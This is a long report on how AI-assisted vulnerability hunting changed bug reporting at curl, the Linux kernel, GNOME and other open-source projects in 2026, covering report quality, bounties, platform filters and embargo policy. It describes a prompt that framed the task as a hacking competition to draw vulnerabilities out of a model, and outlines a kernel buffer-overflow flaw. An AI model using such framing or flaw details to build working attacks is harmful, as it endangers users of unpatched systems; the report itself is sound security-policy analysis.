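Maintainers took about one fewer action per report, such as running a test or proposing a fix, on reports of AI-found bugs than on comparable reports without AI. They replied to fewer than one in five reports of AI-found bugs within 30 days. They did slightly more work than usual when a person had found the bug and used AI to investigate or describe it. Liu and colleagues suggest that reports of AI-found bugs attract little attention because they often describe a possible fault in the code that no user has experienced.

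The biggest difference from curl may be that most of the reports in the study were public and concerned ordinary bugs. Maintainers can leave an odd report in a public bug tracker unanswered for months, but a security team has to find out quickly whether a private report describes a dangerous flaw. The study's validity figures therefore can't be compared with curl's confirmation rate. The closest curl figure is the share of reports that identify any real problem, which is nearly 60%. For the same reason, the low workload in the study doesn't contradict Stenberg's complaints.

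The study also found that maintainers rejected eight of the 34 reproducers that AI had demonstrably written (23.53%), compared with 5.14% of the other reproducers submitted with reports. That seems to conflict with Stenberg's praise for AI-written reproducers. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the AI-written sample is so small. Among reproducers from the same quarter, the odds of rejection were about eight times as high for the AI-written ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about three to nineteen.

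Maintainers also used AI-written reproducers slightly more often than others (38% against 27%), although this difference could be due to chance. Reports in which AI had helped with reproduction or testing had about twice the odds of being valid, while AI help with the writing made no measurable difference. A likely explanation is that many AI-written reproducers work well and a substantial minority don't work at all, perhaps because nobody ran them before sending the report.

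Liu and colleagues tried out their own advice by filing 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs until something fails. They ran each reproducer on the latest version of the software, had colleagues check that the program was being used correctly, disclosed the use of AI and answered maintainers' questions. Maintainers accepted 37 of the reports (70%), rejected two and had not decided on the rest when the study appeared. The acceptance rate for AI-found bugs in the main sample was 26%. These checks probably explain only part of the gap, since fuzzing starts from an actual failure, whereas about half of the AI-found bugs in the main sample came from reading source code.

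## Why the reports improved: better tools, lost bounties or platform filters

Careful checking can make one group's reports more accurate, as Liu and colleagues showed with the 53 they filed. But it is a poor explanation for why reports from many unconnected people improved at several projects within a few months.

In the LinkedIn discussion, Stenberg called better tools the primary reason for the improvement and said that HackerOne "did basically nothing new" that could explain it, according to Elektroniktidningen. When a reader of his April blog post asked why the quality had changed so suddenly in March, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The claim that curl changed nothing was too strong, because it had ended its bounty and changed platforms twice that winter. Careless reporters may have lost interest once there was no money, or HackerOne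 may have started filtering them out.

If better tools raised the quality of reports, it should have risen everywhere at about the same time, whether or not a project paid bounties. If the end of bounties was the cause, quality should have risen only in projects that stopped paying them. If HackerOne's filters were the cause, projects that don't use HackerOne should have seen no change.

| Project | Used HackerOne in early 2026 | Paid for reports | What changed |
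|---|---|---|---|
| curl | Yes, except in February | Until 31 January | Less slop and more good reports from March |
| Node.js | Yes | Until about the end of March | Sharp rise in February, with many reports of real bugs |
| Linux kernel | No | No known change | Good reports by about the end of February |
| glibc | No | No sign of a bounty | More confirmed vulnerabilities from January |
| Vim | No | Not since huntr.dev withdrew | More confirmed vulnerabilities by the end of March |

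### HackerOne's filters

HackerOne's own chronology rules out its filters as the cause of the spring improvement. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026), the company's vice president of operations, dates the start of AI-driven volume to February and the first countermeasures to between April and June. In those months, HackerOne helped customers set minimum Signal scores and review what they paid for, and changed its code of conduct to make people responsible for the quality of reports drafted by AI tools. It began requiring an identity check and stepped up its use of AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates only between July and September. By November, agents were handling nearly half of all reports.

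Lee's account of February and March is more credible because he doesn't credit HackerOne with any improvement in those months, though he had a commercial reason to. He is less convincing about January, which he calls "human-only". curl ended its bounty that month because of AI-written reports, most of which had arrived through HackerOne. He may mean only that the total number of reports had not yet jumped, since he writes that it more than doubled across the industry after more advanced models and tools came out in February.

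Bugcrowd changed its policy on AI slop in March, according to the references in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026). But curl and Node.js used a competing platform, HackerOne, and the kernel used none. Tarreau's statement that most of the kernel's reports were now correct is therefore the clearest evidence against the idea that platform filters improved the reports.

Using HackerOne did not guarantee good reports either. GitHub runs its bug bounty there, and in May its security engineer Jarom Brown said his team was receiving many submissions that showed no real security impact. Some included no demonstration, and others concerned problems GitHub had already listed as ineligible, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

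Node.js also set its own filter, a Signal threshold. This may have improved the reports that got through, but it can't have caused the rise in the number of reports, and it had no effect on reports to the kernel.

HackerOne's later measures may have helped keep quality up. Lee wrote in November that the ratio of useful reports to noise was improving while the number of reports kept reaching new highs. The identity check probably did little for curl, because it applies only to programmes that pay bounties.

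### The end of the bounties

Node.js was still paying bounties when its reports surged in February and March, and when its security lead observed that most reports from AI tools described bugs worth fixing. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded the payments, didn't announce its pause until around the end of March, according to Slashdot. In this case, the surge in AI-assisted research led the fund to pause, not the other way around.

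Vim had lost its bounty earlier, when huntr.dev decided to support only AI and machine-learning projects. huntr.dev had offered money, merchandise and CVE numbers for reports of Vim flaws. Brabandt deleted the offer in *Remove mention of huntr.dev since they do no longer support us* and asked people to email him privately. There is no sign that glibc paid for reports. An outside fund, like the Internet Bug Bounty that paid for Node.js reports, could have paid for them without appearing in glibc's instructions, but nothing suggests that such payments stopped in early 2026.

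The number of confirmed vulnerabilities rose at both projects anyway. This is weaker evidence than the kernel's, because it doesn't show whether the average report improved. Vim's maintainers evidently still worried about bad reports. On 1 April, Brabandt (2026) used *SECURITY.md* to tell people not to submit AI-generated reports without reviewing them carefully, and threatened to ban repeat offenders. He also asked people to report issues one at a time instead of flooding the team with a list.

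Projects didn't need to offer money to attract slop either. Brockmeier recounts that an audience member at FOSDEM told Stenberg their project had never had a bounty but had seen a 600% increase in such reports. But Stenberg thought many of curl's reporters were after the money, and pointed out that they labelled every report critical, the category with the highest reward.

Reports to curl fell briefly after it stopped paying for them. By late January, Stenberg had counted twenty submissions that year, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). The following month, with no bounty and GitHub as the official channel, the team received only eight, one of which it confirmed as a vulnerability. New reports arrived as soon as HackerOne reopened, and Stenberg remarked in his weekly email of 27 February 2026 that they seemed to have been waiting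 for it. Since curl still paid no bounty, the move to GitHub probably explains much of the February lull.

Stenberg was therefore right about volume when he said on 4 February that ending the bounty "may not make much difference", but he had only a few days of data. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) also reports that submissions to curl did not drop after it stopped paying. That is true of the months after February, but not of February itself.

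Ending the bounty may have affected the amount of slop more than the total number of reports. Slop was rarer in March than before the bounty ended, even though HackerOne was open again. In his weekly email of 13 March, Daniel Stenberg noted that no reporter had asked about the missing reward. Perhaps the people who wanted money had gone elsewhere. GitHub, which still paid bounties, complained of weak reports in May. Liu and colleagues cite Google's decision to pause vulnerability submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October, which BleepingComputer linked to a surge of AI spam. These cases fit the idea that rewards attract careless reports even when the tools are good. But both companies are much bigger targets than curl and may attract more junk for other reasons.

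### The tools that researchers credit

The model most clearly connected to the change is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026. On the day of its release, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported using it to find more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. They gave the model a virtual machine (a simulated computer) containing a project's code, debuggers and other ordinary tools, but no special instructions for finding flaws. They looked mainly for memory corruption, because a crash shows that a flaw is real. Claude then criticised its own findings and removed duplicates, and human researchers checked every flaw before reporting it.

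Being able to run the code makes a big difference. In GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, Claude first tried fuzzing and then reading the code, and found nothing important either way. It then went through the history of changes, noticed a security fix and looked for other places that needed the same fix. It found one and built a file that crashed the program. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, contrasts this with the common practice in 2025 of asking a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write a vulnerability report, which sometimes worked very well but mostly produced slop. An agent that has to make the program crash can discard many of its wrong ideas before a maintainer sees them.

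Nicholas Carlini also used Opus 4.6 on the Linux kernel, through Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) describes how he used a short script to go through the kernel's files one by one. For each file, he told Claude that it was taking part in a hacking competition and asked for the most serious vulnerability, with a hint to look at that file.

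One of the results was a flaw from 2003 in the code that shares files over a network. An attacker uses one computer to lock a file, giving an unusually long name of 1,024 bytes for the lock's owner, and a second computer to request the same lock. The server's refusal includes the owner's name, which makes it 1,056 bytes long, but the kernel had set aside only 112 bytes for it. The rest overwrites other kernel memory with data the attacker chose. Developers have since fixed the flaw, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026).

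Carlini then tried to repeat his results with two older Claude models, released about two months apart, the later one about four months before Opus 4.6. The older models found only a small fraction of the flaws. This is the best evidence for the tools explanation, because the researcher and the target stayed the same and no bounty or platform was involved. Carlini works for the company that sells the models, and Lynch gives no counts for the older ones. But kernel maintainers could check the flaws themselves, and Lynch found five that Carlini had either fixed or reported to them.

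Carlini's reports can't account for the flood. He had several hundred more crashes that he had not sent to the kernel developers, because he had not had time to check them and did not want to send potential slop. Other people with the same model may have sent theirs without waiting to check them.

curl's maintainers also had evidence from their own use of AI. In mid-March Stenberg set one of their analysers to its most thorough level and got almost a hundred issues, which he estimated in his email of 20 March to be 80 to 90% accurate. Neither a bounty nor HackerOne could have influenced that result. However, his estimate for ZeroPath in 2025, about 20% false positives, was almost as good, and at that time curl was still drowning in slop. A good tool in the hands of someone like Rogers was evidently not enough to improve the average report.

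Access to AI tools may therefore have changed as much as their quality in early 2026. Rogers had used specialised commercial products, whereas Carlini and Nguyen used a general-purpose model with a short prompt. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026), expected that much important vulnerability research would soon consist of pointing an agent at some code and typing "find me zero days". Nguyen had just found his Vim flaw in nearly that way.

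The change is harder to connect to any single release. Opus 4.6 came out shortly before the rise that HackerOne and Node.js saw in February and the improvement that Kroah-Hartman noticed near the end of that month. But Tarreau dated the kernel's increase to the beginning of the year, and *The AIpocalypse* puts the jump in exploitation ability three to four months before April. Either the tools had already improved by then, or more people had started using existing ones. The OpenJS Foundation attributes the February rise to "AI agent-assisted scanning tools" without naming any.

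On 13 March, Stenberg said that Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security seemed to have already reported most of what they could find in curl's existing code. He compared them to earlier code analysers and fuzzers, which had each turned up a burst of bugs before things returned to normal. Three weeks later he complained of record numbers of reports. The three tools may have improved again, but outsiders were also using others. In June he wrote that people were throwing curl's code at "all kinds of different AIs". Since reporters rarely say which one they used, nobody can work out how many of the reports came from Opus 4.6, Codex Security or anything else.

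### What curl alone can't settle

At curl, the bounty, the platform and the available tools all changed within about two months.

| Period in 2026 | Bounty | Official channel | Security reports to curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Yes | HackerOne | 20 by late in the month |
| February | No | GitHub | 8, with some slop |
| March | No | HackerOne | 6 in the week to the 20th, with less slop |
| Mid-April | No | HackerOne | One every 20 hours on average |
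| Late October | No | HackerOne | About 10 a day for several days |

Both the bounty and the tools changed between January and March, so comparing the two months can't show which change reduced the slop. February adds little, because eight reports are too few to measure quality and the change of platform probably affected who sent them. According to TechRadar, Stenberg said that even in January one batch of reports contained some "true and proper bugs", though no vulnerabilities.

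The growth in reports after March is easier to explain. curl still paid no bounties and still used HackerOne, but reports came about eight times as often during the October burst as in April. HackerOne's new filters, if they affected curl at all, should have reduced the number. The obvious remaining causes are better tools or more people using them.

curl's published HackerOne reports offer a way to separate the effects of money and tools. If the people who sent slop in January were sending accurate reports by April, their tools or their habits had improved. If they had disappeared and other people had taken their place, the end of the bounty would deserve more of the credit. The comparison would be imperfect, because banned reporters could always come back under a new name.

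## What to do with the reports: keep them secret, publish them, filter them or refuse them

When several people run similar AI tools on the same code, they often find the same flaw within days. An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, so it protects them less when anyone with the same tool could find the flaw that week. Developers argued about this in late April 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, started the discussion. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo.

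Stanley also worried about maintainers who use public AI services to write fixes and advisories. He wrote that the companies behind these services train new models on what people type, so a secret flaw might later appear in an answer to somebody else. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Clemens Lang of Red Hat's cryptography team reported that independent groups using language models were already finding the same flaw while it was under embargo.

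Tarreau went further the next day. "Embargoes now play against security," he wrote, because users stay exposed while maintainers wait, and anyone might find the same flaw by luck. He didn't think an attacker needed the best model, since a determined attacker could run a small one several times and help it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each scan of a project has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, and that outsiders run 40 independent scans during a 90-day embargo. The chance that at least one scan finds the flaw is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. It drops to about 49% for a 30-day embargo with 13 scans, and to about 14% for a one-week embargo with three. But if the flaw is so well hidden that each scan has only a 0.1% chance of finding it, the chance over 40 scans is about 4%. A long embargo is therefore of little use when a flaw is easy to find, but can still be worthwhile when it is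 hard to find.

It is less clear how many flaws are easy in this sense. Tarreau said in March that each day two people reported the same bug, but the kernel's list was receiving five to ten reports a day, so most of them probably had no duplicate that day. ROI AI (2026), which had sent OpenStack a dozen reports, objected in the same discussion that Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate and that people were exaggerating the problem. But a dozen reports to one project are too few to show how common such flaws are.

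Stanley ended up more cautious than he had started. He noted the objection that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with one amounts to saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. He decided to keep telling his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary. Coopersmith (2026) thought other overloaded maintainers seemed to agree with Stanley's first instinct, and pointed to the Linux kernel and to BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that look up internet names.

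Embargoes are also hard work. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) explains that maintainers can't put a secret fix in their public code, so they can't run their usual automated tests or ask outsiders to review it. Node.js had run into the same problem with its test system. Maintainers also have to remember who knows what about each flaw, and most leaks happen because somebody forgot a step. Bressers exaggerates when he writes that every project does this 100 times a month, since curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in ten and a half months.

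### The case for secrecy

Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel, shows what can happen when details come out before a fix is ready. Together the flaws let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the kernel's public networking list. On 7 May he gave the details and a working exploit to the private list for Linux distributions. Someone else published an exploit for one of the flaws the same day. Kim then released everything, with the distributions' agreement, although one of the flaws still had no patch on 8 May. Nobody knows who published the earlier exploit, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*.

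Opponents of embargoes can point out that this one failed within hours of the distributions learning the details. Kim's patches had also been public for days, and a careful reader could have worked out the flaws from them. But the distributions then faced a working exploit before they had updates for their users, which is what an embargo is meant to prevent.

Users also update slowly. In December, Debian 12 still lacked fixes for many of the year's glibc flaws, and curl runs in cars and kitchen equipment that may rarely get updates. An embargo can't make anyone update sooner, but publishing a flaw before its fix lengthens an already long period of exposure.

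Tarreau avoids embargoes by merging and releasing fixes quickly and leaving unneeded details out of the commit messages, the notes that describe each change. In a message that Ruano Rincón (2026) quoted in May, Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also hides security fixes from the people who package the software or build on it. They can't read every change in every project, so they may not notice that they need to act.

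Some researchers may also stop reporting. When OpenStack made public a flaw that ROI AI considered serious, ROI AI was disappointed and wrote that it would not have reported the flaw if it had known OpenStack would do this. If Tarreau is right, somebody else would soon have reported it anyway, but that is much less certain for a flaw that is hard to find.

### The rules at the Linux kernel, GNOME and curl

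The Linux kernel's developers changed their rules for reporting security bugs in May. Tarreau submitted a new text on the 9th, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, said on the 12th that he had applied it. Under the documentation's *Security bugs*, anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public". They may write to a public mailing list but must not include the reproducer. Instead, they mention that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately. The new rule extends an exception in an earlier version, which already allowed public reports of flaws found by a widely available scanner.

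Withholding the reproducer may not delay attackers for long, because AI tools can now write one easily. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the next paragraph of the same page, which tells people to report privately if they are unsure whether something is a security bug. The page doesn't say which instruction applies to someone who used AI and is unsure. For flaws that stay private, the developers will delay a finished fix by at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

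Tarreau also wrote a threat model for the kernel so that people would send fewer ordinary bugs to the security team. It generally excludes bugs that appear only when someone mounts a crafted disk image, and attacks that need physical access, a fake USB device or billions of attempts.

Torvalds defended the new rule in the same announcement in which he called the private list almost unmanageable. He said people with the same tools were finding the same bugs, and the security team spent all its time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) quotes him as calling this "entirely pointless churn" and AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret". He had a good point about the list, because reporters can't see what others have sent there, so secrecy adds to the duplicates. But "by definition"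 goes too far, because AI can find a flaw that nobody else finds for months. The kernel's developers don't appear to have published figures on whether duplicates have become rarer since May.

Michael Catanzaro used to keep security reports for GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, confidential for up to 90 days, the usual period in the industry. For flaws reported on or after 1 August 2026, he publishes the report when the maintainers fix the flaw or after 30 days, whichever comes first. In *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026), he called the kernel's rule "pretty extreme" and considered it unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressure to fix a public flaw urgently.

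Catanzaro based the new deadline on the fact that GNOME's maintainers usually fix a flaw within one to three weeks or never fix it. When they didn't fix a flaw, the remaining weeks of secrecy only delayed outsiders from seeing it and perhaps fixing it. He thought 30 days would probably have suited GNOME better even without AI.

His rule applies to all reports, whether or not AI played a part. Reporters rarely disclose their use of AI, and reports made without AI have become unusual. This is also a problem for the kernel's rule, which depends on reporters being honest about their tools. If nearly everyone uses AI and admits it, the kernel's exception will cover nearly every report.

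GNOME has no published result yet, and Catanzaro, who ran the process, has left it. He had tracked GNOME's security reports since November 2020 and was getting tired of the work, so he announced that he would take no new reports from 1 November. Nobody else was doing the job at the time.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker on GitHub and has kept only high and critical ones private on HackerOne. Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the avalanche of reports was the only reason for the change. Anyone unsure of a flaw's severity can still report it on HackerOne first. If the team rates the flaw low or medium, it closes and publishes the report and asks the reporter to continue on GitHub.

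The change is smaller than it sounds, because curl's fixes for minor flaws were already public, though not labelled as security fixes. Attackers can now read about such a flaw as soon as somebody reports it, before a fix exists. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives them slightly more time to exploit it, so he limits the rule to less serious flaws. He isn't worried that people will post a serious flaw in public by mistake, since reporters almost never understate how serious a flaw is.

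In return, Stenberg hopes to get help from researchers who use AI. Whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities, they immediately search the fixes for omissions and the rest of the code for similar mistakes. If they see the fixes earlier, they can do this before the release. Stenberg writes that handling reports publicly doesn't reduce the work per report, but more people may share it.

A maintainer first labels each public report as awaiting assessment. Anyone can comment, and the team then rates the flaw as low or medium severity or decides it isn't a vulnerability. Outsiders can also challenge that decision, as Stenberg explained in early November. The maintainers fix a confirmed flaw in public but don't send the full record to the CVE catalogue until they release the corrected version, perhaps several weeks later. Most security tools use the catalogue, not curl's issue tracker, so an attacker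 who follows the tracker can know about a flaw well before most users do.

| Project | In force since | Flaws covered | When they become public | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | May 2026 | Those found with AI | At once | The reproducer |
| GNOME | 1 August 2026 | All | When fixed, or after 30 days | The report until then |
| curl | 26 October 2026 | Low and medium severity | At once | High and critical flaws until the release |

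The HTTP/2 flaw that Luna Tong found in curl with Anthropic's scanner shows how much these rules differ. Tong reported it on 15 September. curl rated it high severity, kept it secret and released the fix 29 days after the report. A rule like the kernel's would have made the flaw public at the start because AI had found it. GNOME's deadline would have expired one day after the release.

A week before the release, Stenberg announced that a serious flaw existed but gave no details. He also planned to warn the distributions and curl's paying support customers in advance. Nothing suggests that anyone else published the flaw in the meantime. This is a counterexample to the idea that AI-found flaws are public by definition, though one case can't show that embargoes usually hold.

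curl's new rule got its first real test on 5 November, when Anthropic emailed its 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg filed them on GitHub himself, one issue at a time, and spread them over several days to spare his team. The maintainers had reached a first verdict on all 45 by the 18th. He credits this to the maintainers' hard work and doesn't mention any help from outside. At the end of his post he asks readers to comment, send fixes and review advisories. That was less than four weeks after the rule took effect, so outsiders may simply not have got used to it.

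### Filtering reports, or refusing them for a month

Some projects try to reduce the number of reports that maintainers have to read. Node.js does this with its Signal threshold, which is based on a reporter's past record. Since May, GitHub has required a working demonstration of the attack and its consequences, according to Help Net Security. Under the kernel's new rules, a report should be in plain text, with a short summary at the top and a reproducer that the reporter has tested. Maintainers may ignore AI-assisted reports that don't meet these requirements.

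Requiring reporters to demonstrate the flaw is the fairer filter, since a newcomer who has found a real one can do that. It wouldn't help curl much, because many of its reports already include a good reproducer.

Filters and overload can also put off good researchers. Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, complained that companies now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He said he couldn't see himself sending original research to programmes that don't distinguish him from someone without credibility, even those he had contributed to for a decade.

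curl went furthest and refused everyone for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced in mid-June that the project would accept no vulnerability reports between 1 July and the morning of 3 August, by email or on HackerOne. The rules for organisations that assign CVE numbers require an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. When someone pointed this out to him, he replied that the organisation above curl in the CVE system could step in if necessary. It never had to.

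Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing proposed features and improving the documentation. One person wrote to his private address about a vulnerability, and he ignored the email. Several other projects also took a break, and the OpenJS Foundation later paused its CVE work.

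The team had feared a surge of reports when it reopened. The first report arrived after half an hour, but only seven came in that week, and the team confirmed one of them as a low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. That was about the normal rate for May, with no sign of a month's backlog. Researchers may have stopped looking at curl while it was closed, or they may have sent their findings later. Stenberg is also on security teams at other projects, where reports did not really slow down in July.

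He didn't know in August whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, though he said it would surprise him if they had. This is hard to find out because an attacker who discovered a flaw in July and kept quiet wouldn't show up in curl's statistics.

### What maintainers owe to reporters and users

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, taught new team members that they could ignore any ordinary bug report but not a vulnerability report. Researchers told the project about vulnerabilities it didn't know of and kept them secret until it had a fix. In return, the team owed them a quick answer and public credit.

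Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that AI has removed both reasons. Language models are as good as almost any security researcher, and maintainers can run them too, so the knowledge is no longer scarce. Secrecy matters less because attackers can also use models. The difficult part now is deciding which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that. He writes that reading the security inbox is about as productive as going through a model's raw output.

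A few days earlier, Valsorda had argued that curl's July break went too far. By the time he published his post, he could no longer show that answering reports was the best way for maintainers to protect users.

Valsorda's argument works well for flaws that many people can find, but the flaw Tong found is harder to fit in. Several companies and many individuals had already used AI to search curl for bugs by September, and she still found its worst flaw in almost three years. Frederik Braun replied to Valsorda that some reports remain special and that projects should publish clearer standards for them. Valsorda agreed, and he expects security teams to need a quick way to pick out the most severe reports and those from people they trust.

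In other replies, Avery Pennarun expected projects to eventually release fewer flaws, which would make flaws hard to find again. Juho Forsén, who has reported many flaws in Go, wanted teams to build closer relationships with individual researchers. Valsorda saw the appeal but wasn't sure the effort would often be worthwhile. William Woodruff, who triages well over a dozen reports a week, said that many describe real defects whose effect on users is unclear. He now leans against keeping reports secret. He also sees one advantage in duplicate reports, since a project can ban someone who sends slop and wait for a better report of the same flaw.

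Some people who object to AI on ethical grounds want maintainers to ignore every report that involved it. Stenberg replied in October that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it, and that pretending otherwise would betray those users. Open-source licences give no guarantee, so curl has no legal duty to fix anything. But the project has a reputation to protect, and some of its developers sell support contracts that include secure releases.

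Bressers puts more weight on the licence, which provides the software "as is". He tells developers that they owe strangers nothing and can ask for a job or a donation if a company demands an immediate fix. He still expects developers to fix the flaws eventually, which brings his position closer to Stenberg's. Stenberg's refusal to ignore reports is consistent with the July break, because curl asked reporters to come back in August and didn't turn anyone away for using AI.

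Projects that ban AI-written content refuse vulnerability reports that contain it, and GNOME respects those bans. Since most vulnerability reports now contain AI-written text, Catanzaro stopped forwarding reports to these projects. He closes each report in GNOME's tracker and tells the maintainers that it exists. When he announced this, those maintainers could not open confidential reports in the tracker, so they would learn that someone had reported a flaw but not what it was. He was considering giving all GNOME developers access.

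On oss-security, David A. Wheeler, a specialist in open-source security, defended Catanzaro for respecting the projects' wishes but called the outcome absurd. He thought it fine to reject bad reports, but said that projects that reject true ones put their users at risk. Collin Funk (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, replied that someone has to identify the bad reports first, which takes time when they are long and exaggerate the danger.

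Wheeler is right about the risk, and a small project might accept it for the reason Funk gave. A project could lower that risk by exempting vulnerability reports from its ban, as Catanzaro suggested, but it would then have to read those reports.

### The strain on maintainers

In May, when curl was receiving more than one report a day, Stenberg said he was working more than ever before. He has worked full-time on curl since 2019, typically 50 hours a week. His wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time. He was worried about his teammates and thought he might soon have to work less.

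He spent almost all his days on the reports. For each one, he had to check the claim and judge how serious it was. If it was real, he also had to write a fix, find out when the mistake had entered the code, draft an advisory and discuss everything with the reporter and the team. Any report he left for later joined a list of possible security holes he had no control over, and he found that list a mental burden. He wrote that the team could have ignored the reports, but they felt responsible for software they had helped put on every device.

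The work has not become lighter since. In October, Stenberg wrote that all of curl's key maintainers felt strained and overloaded. He is better placed than most because curl's support customers pay him to do this full-time, while a volunteer with three hours a week can't handle a flood of reports by working longer days.

### Patches, money and staff

Torvalds told people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation and write a patch, so that they add something to what the AI did. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, calls writing a fix "not optional", on the grounds that an assistant able to find a bug can nearly always fix it. The assistant must also test the fix and state what it could not check, and a human has to send the result. Stenberg's guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports* also asks for a patch and says one that gets 80% of the way there is still valuable.

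AI-written patches save some time, but maintainers still have to check them, as Kroah-Hartman found in his experiment and curl's team found with Anthropic's scanner. Patches also do little to reduce the other work Stenberg described, such as judging severity and writing the advisory.

Stenberg would rather have money to pay more developers. In May he asked companies that use curl commercially to buy support contracts, though he didn't expect much to change. curl had promised to keep helping paying customers during the July break, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. Many may also never have heard about the break because they get curl through a distribution or another company's product.

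He half-seriously envied projects that had shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them then received enough funding to hire several full-time engineers. The OpenJS Foundation's new fund reserves half its money for maintainers and doesn't depend on a disaster, but it covers only Node.js so far.

Companies have also lent staff, though not always for the work maintainers most need done. The Trail of Bits engineer who spent a week on curl in June gave the team another list of issues to assess. The engineer could have relieved the team by working on the reports it already had instead.

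## Whether proprietary code is affected in the same way

All 28 projects on Stenberg's Mastodon list are open source, so the poll can't show what is happening to proprietary code, whose owners usually keep the source private. Stenberg reportedly said that proprietary code is probably affected too, but Elektroniktidningen's account of the LinkedIn discussion doesn't include the remark, so its wording and setting are unconfirmed.

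Two statements Stenberg published later come close. On 22 April, he called the trend "universal" and wrote that he expected to see the same pattern in many other projects. He had just listed open-source projects, though, and may have had only those in mind. On 6 October, a slide for his talk at Netnod read "Going proprietary is no fix". He was rejecting the idea that a project could escape the flood by hiding its source code, but the slides don't give his reasons.

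Proprietary code is affected in the same way as open-source code if it contains as many undiscovered flaws, AI tools can find them, and outsiders send its owners a similar flood of reports. There is good evidence that AI tools find many flaws in proprietary code, but much weaker evidence that outsiders report them in comparable numbers.

### How many flaws proprietary code contains

Much proprietary software is partly open source. Stenberg's slides show modern software as custom code on top of many open components, and curl is often one of them. Apple has included curl in every version of its desktop operating system since 25 September 2001 and later added libcurl to its phone and watch operating systems, as Stenberg noted on the 25th anniversary. Microsoft bundles curl with Windows. A closed product that contains curl also contains curl's flaws, although some matter only if the product uses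 the affected feature.

Copies of libcurl bundled with other applications can remain vulnerable long after the curl team has fixed the original. In late summer 2026, staff at a large US power infrastructure company asked Stenberg to update a libcurl file that their scanner had flagged in a Windows system folder. He couldn't, because an unknown application had installed it, and only whoever built that copy could safely replace it. Thousands of Windows applications use libcurl, and one computer may hold several copies of different ages. Some applications build the library into their own program file, where a scanner is less likely to detect it.

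The argument that proprietary code is also affected rests on the claim that programmers at companies make the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, wrote that AI tools had found many new instances of familiar errors but no new kind of vulnerability. curl is written in C, which lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, but according to Stenberg, only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November would probably have been avoided in a language that prevents such errors. The other 67 came from mistakes that a programmer could also have made in a safer language.

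Large vendors can pay people to look for these mistakes, which might leave fewer for AI to find. But curl's maintainers had used fuzzing, conventional analysers and paid audits for years, and AI tools still found hundreds of bugs in curl. Stenberg expects any project that hasn't yet scanned its code with AI to find a "huge number" of flaws when it does. His experience is mostly with open source, but the prediction seems at least as plausible for a business application whose code only a handful of employees have ever read.

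It is much harder to show that proprietary code has *as many* flaws. curl's 81 vulnerabilities came from about 176,000 lines of code, or roughly one per 2,200 lines. Calculating a similar figure for Microsoft would require knowing the size of every product it fixed, and the result would still count only the flaws that somebody had found.

The AI scan that Contrast Security used to estimate triage costs produced 3,560 findings in 1.8 million lines of code, about one for every 500 lines, and rated 1,000 of them high severity. The company called the program an "enterprise application", so it was probably proprietary. But the findings were unchecked. If 11% of them were vulnerabilities, the share curl confirmed from Anthropic's list in November, there would be about 390, or one for every 4,600 lines. That is less than half curl's rate, but it doesn't settle which kind of code has more flaws,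 because the figure comes from one scan, whereas many people spent most of a year searching curl with different tools.

### Microsoft's 1,413 fixes in October

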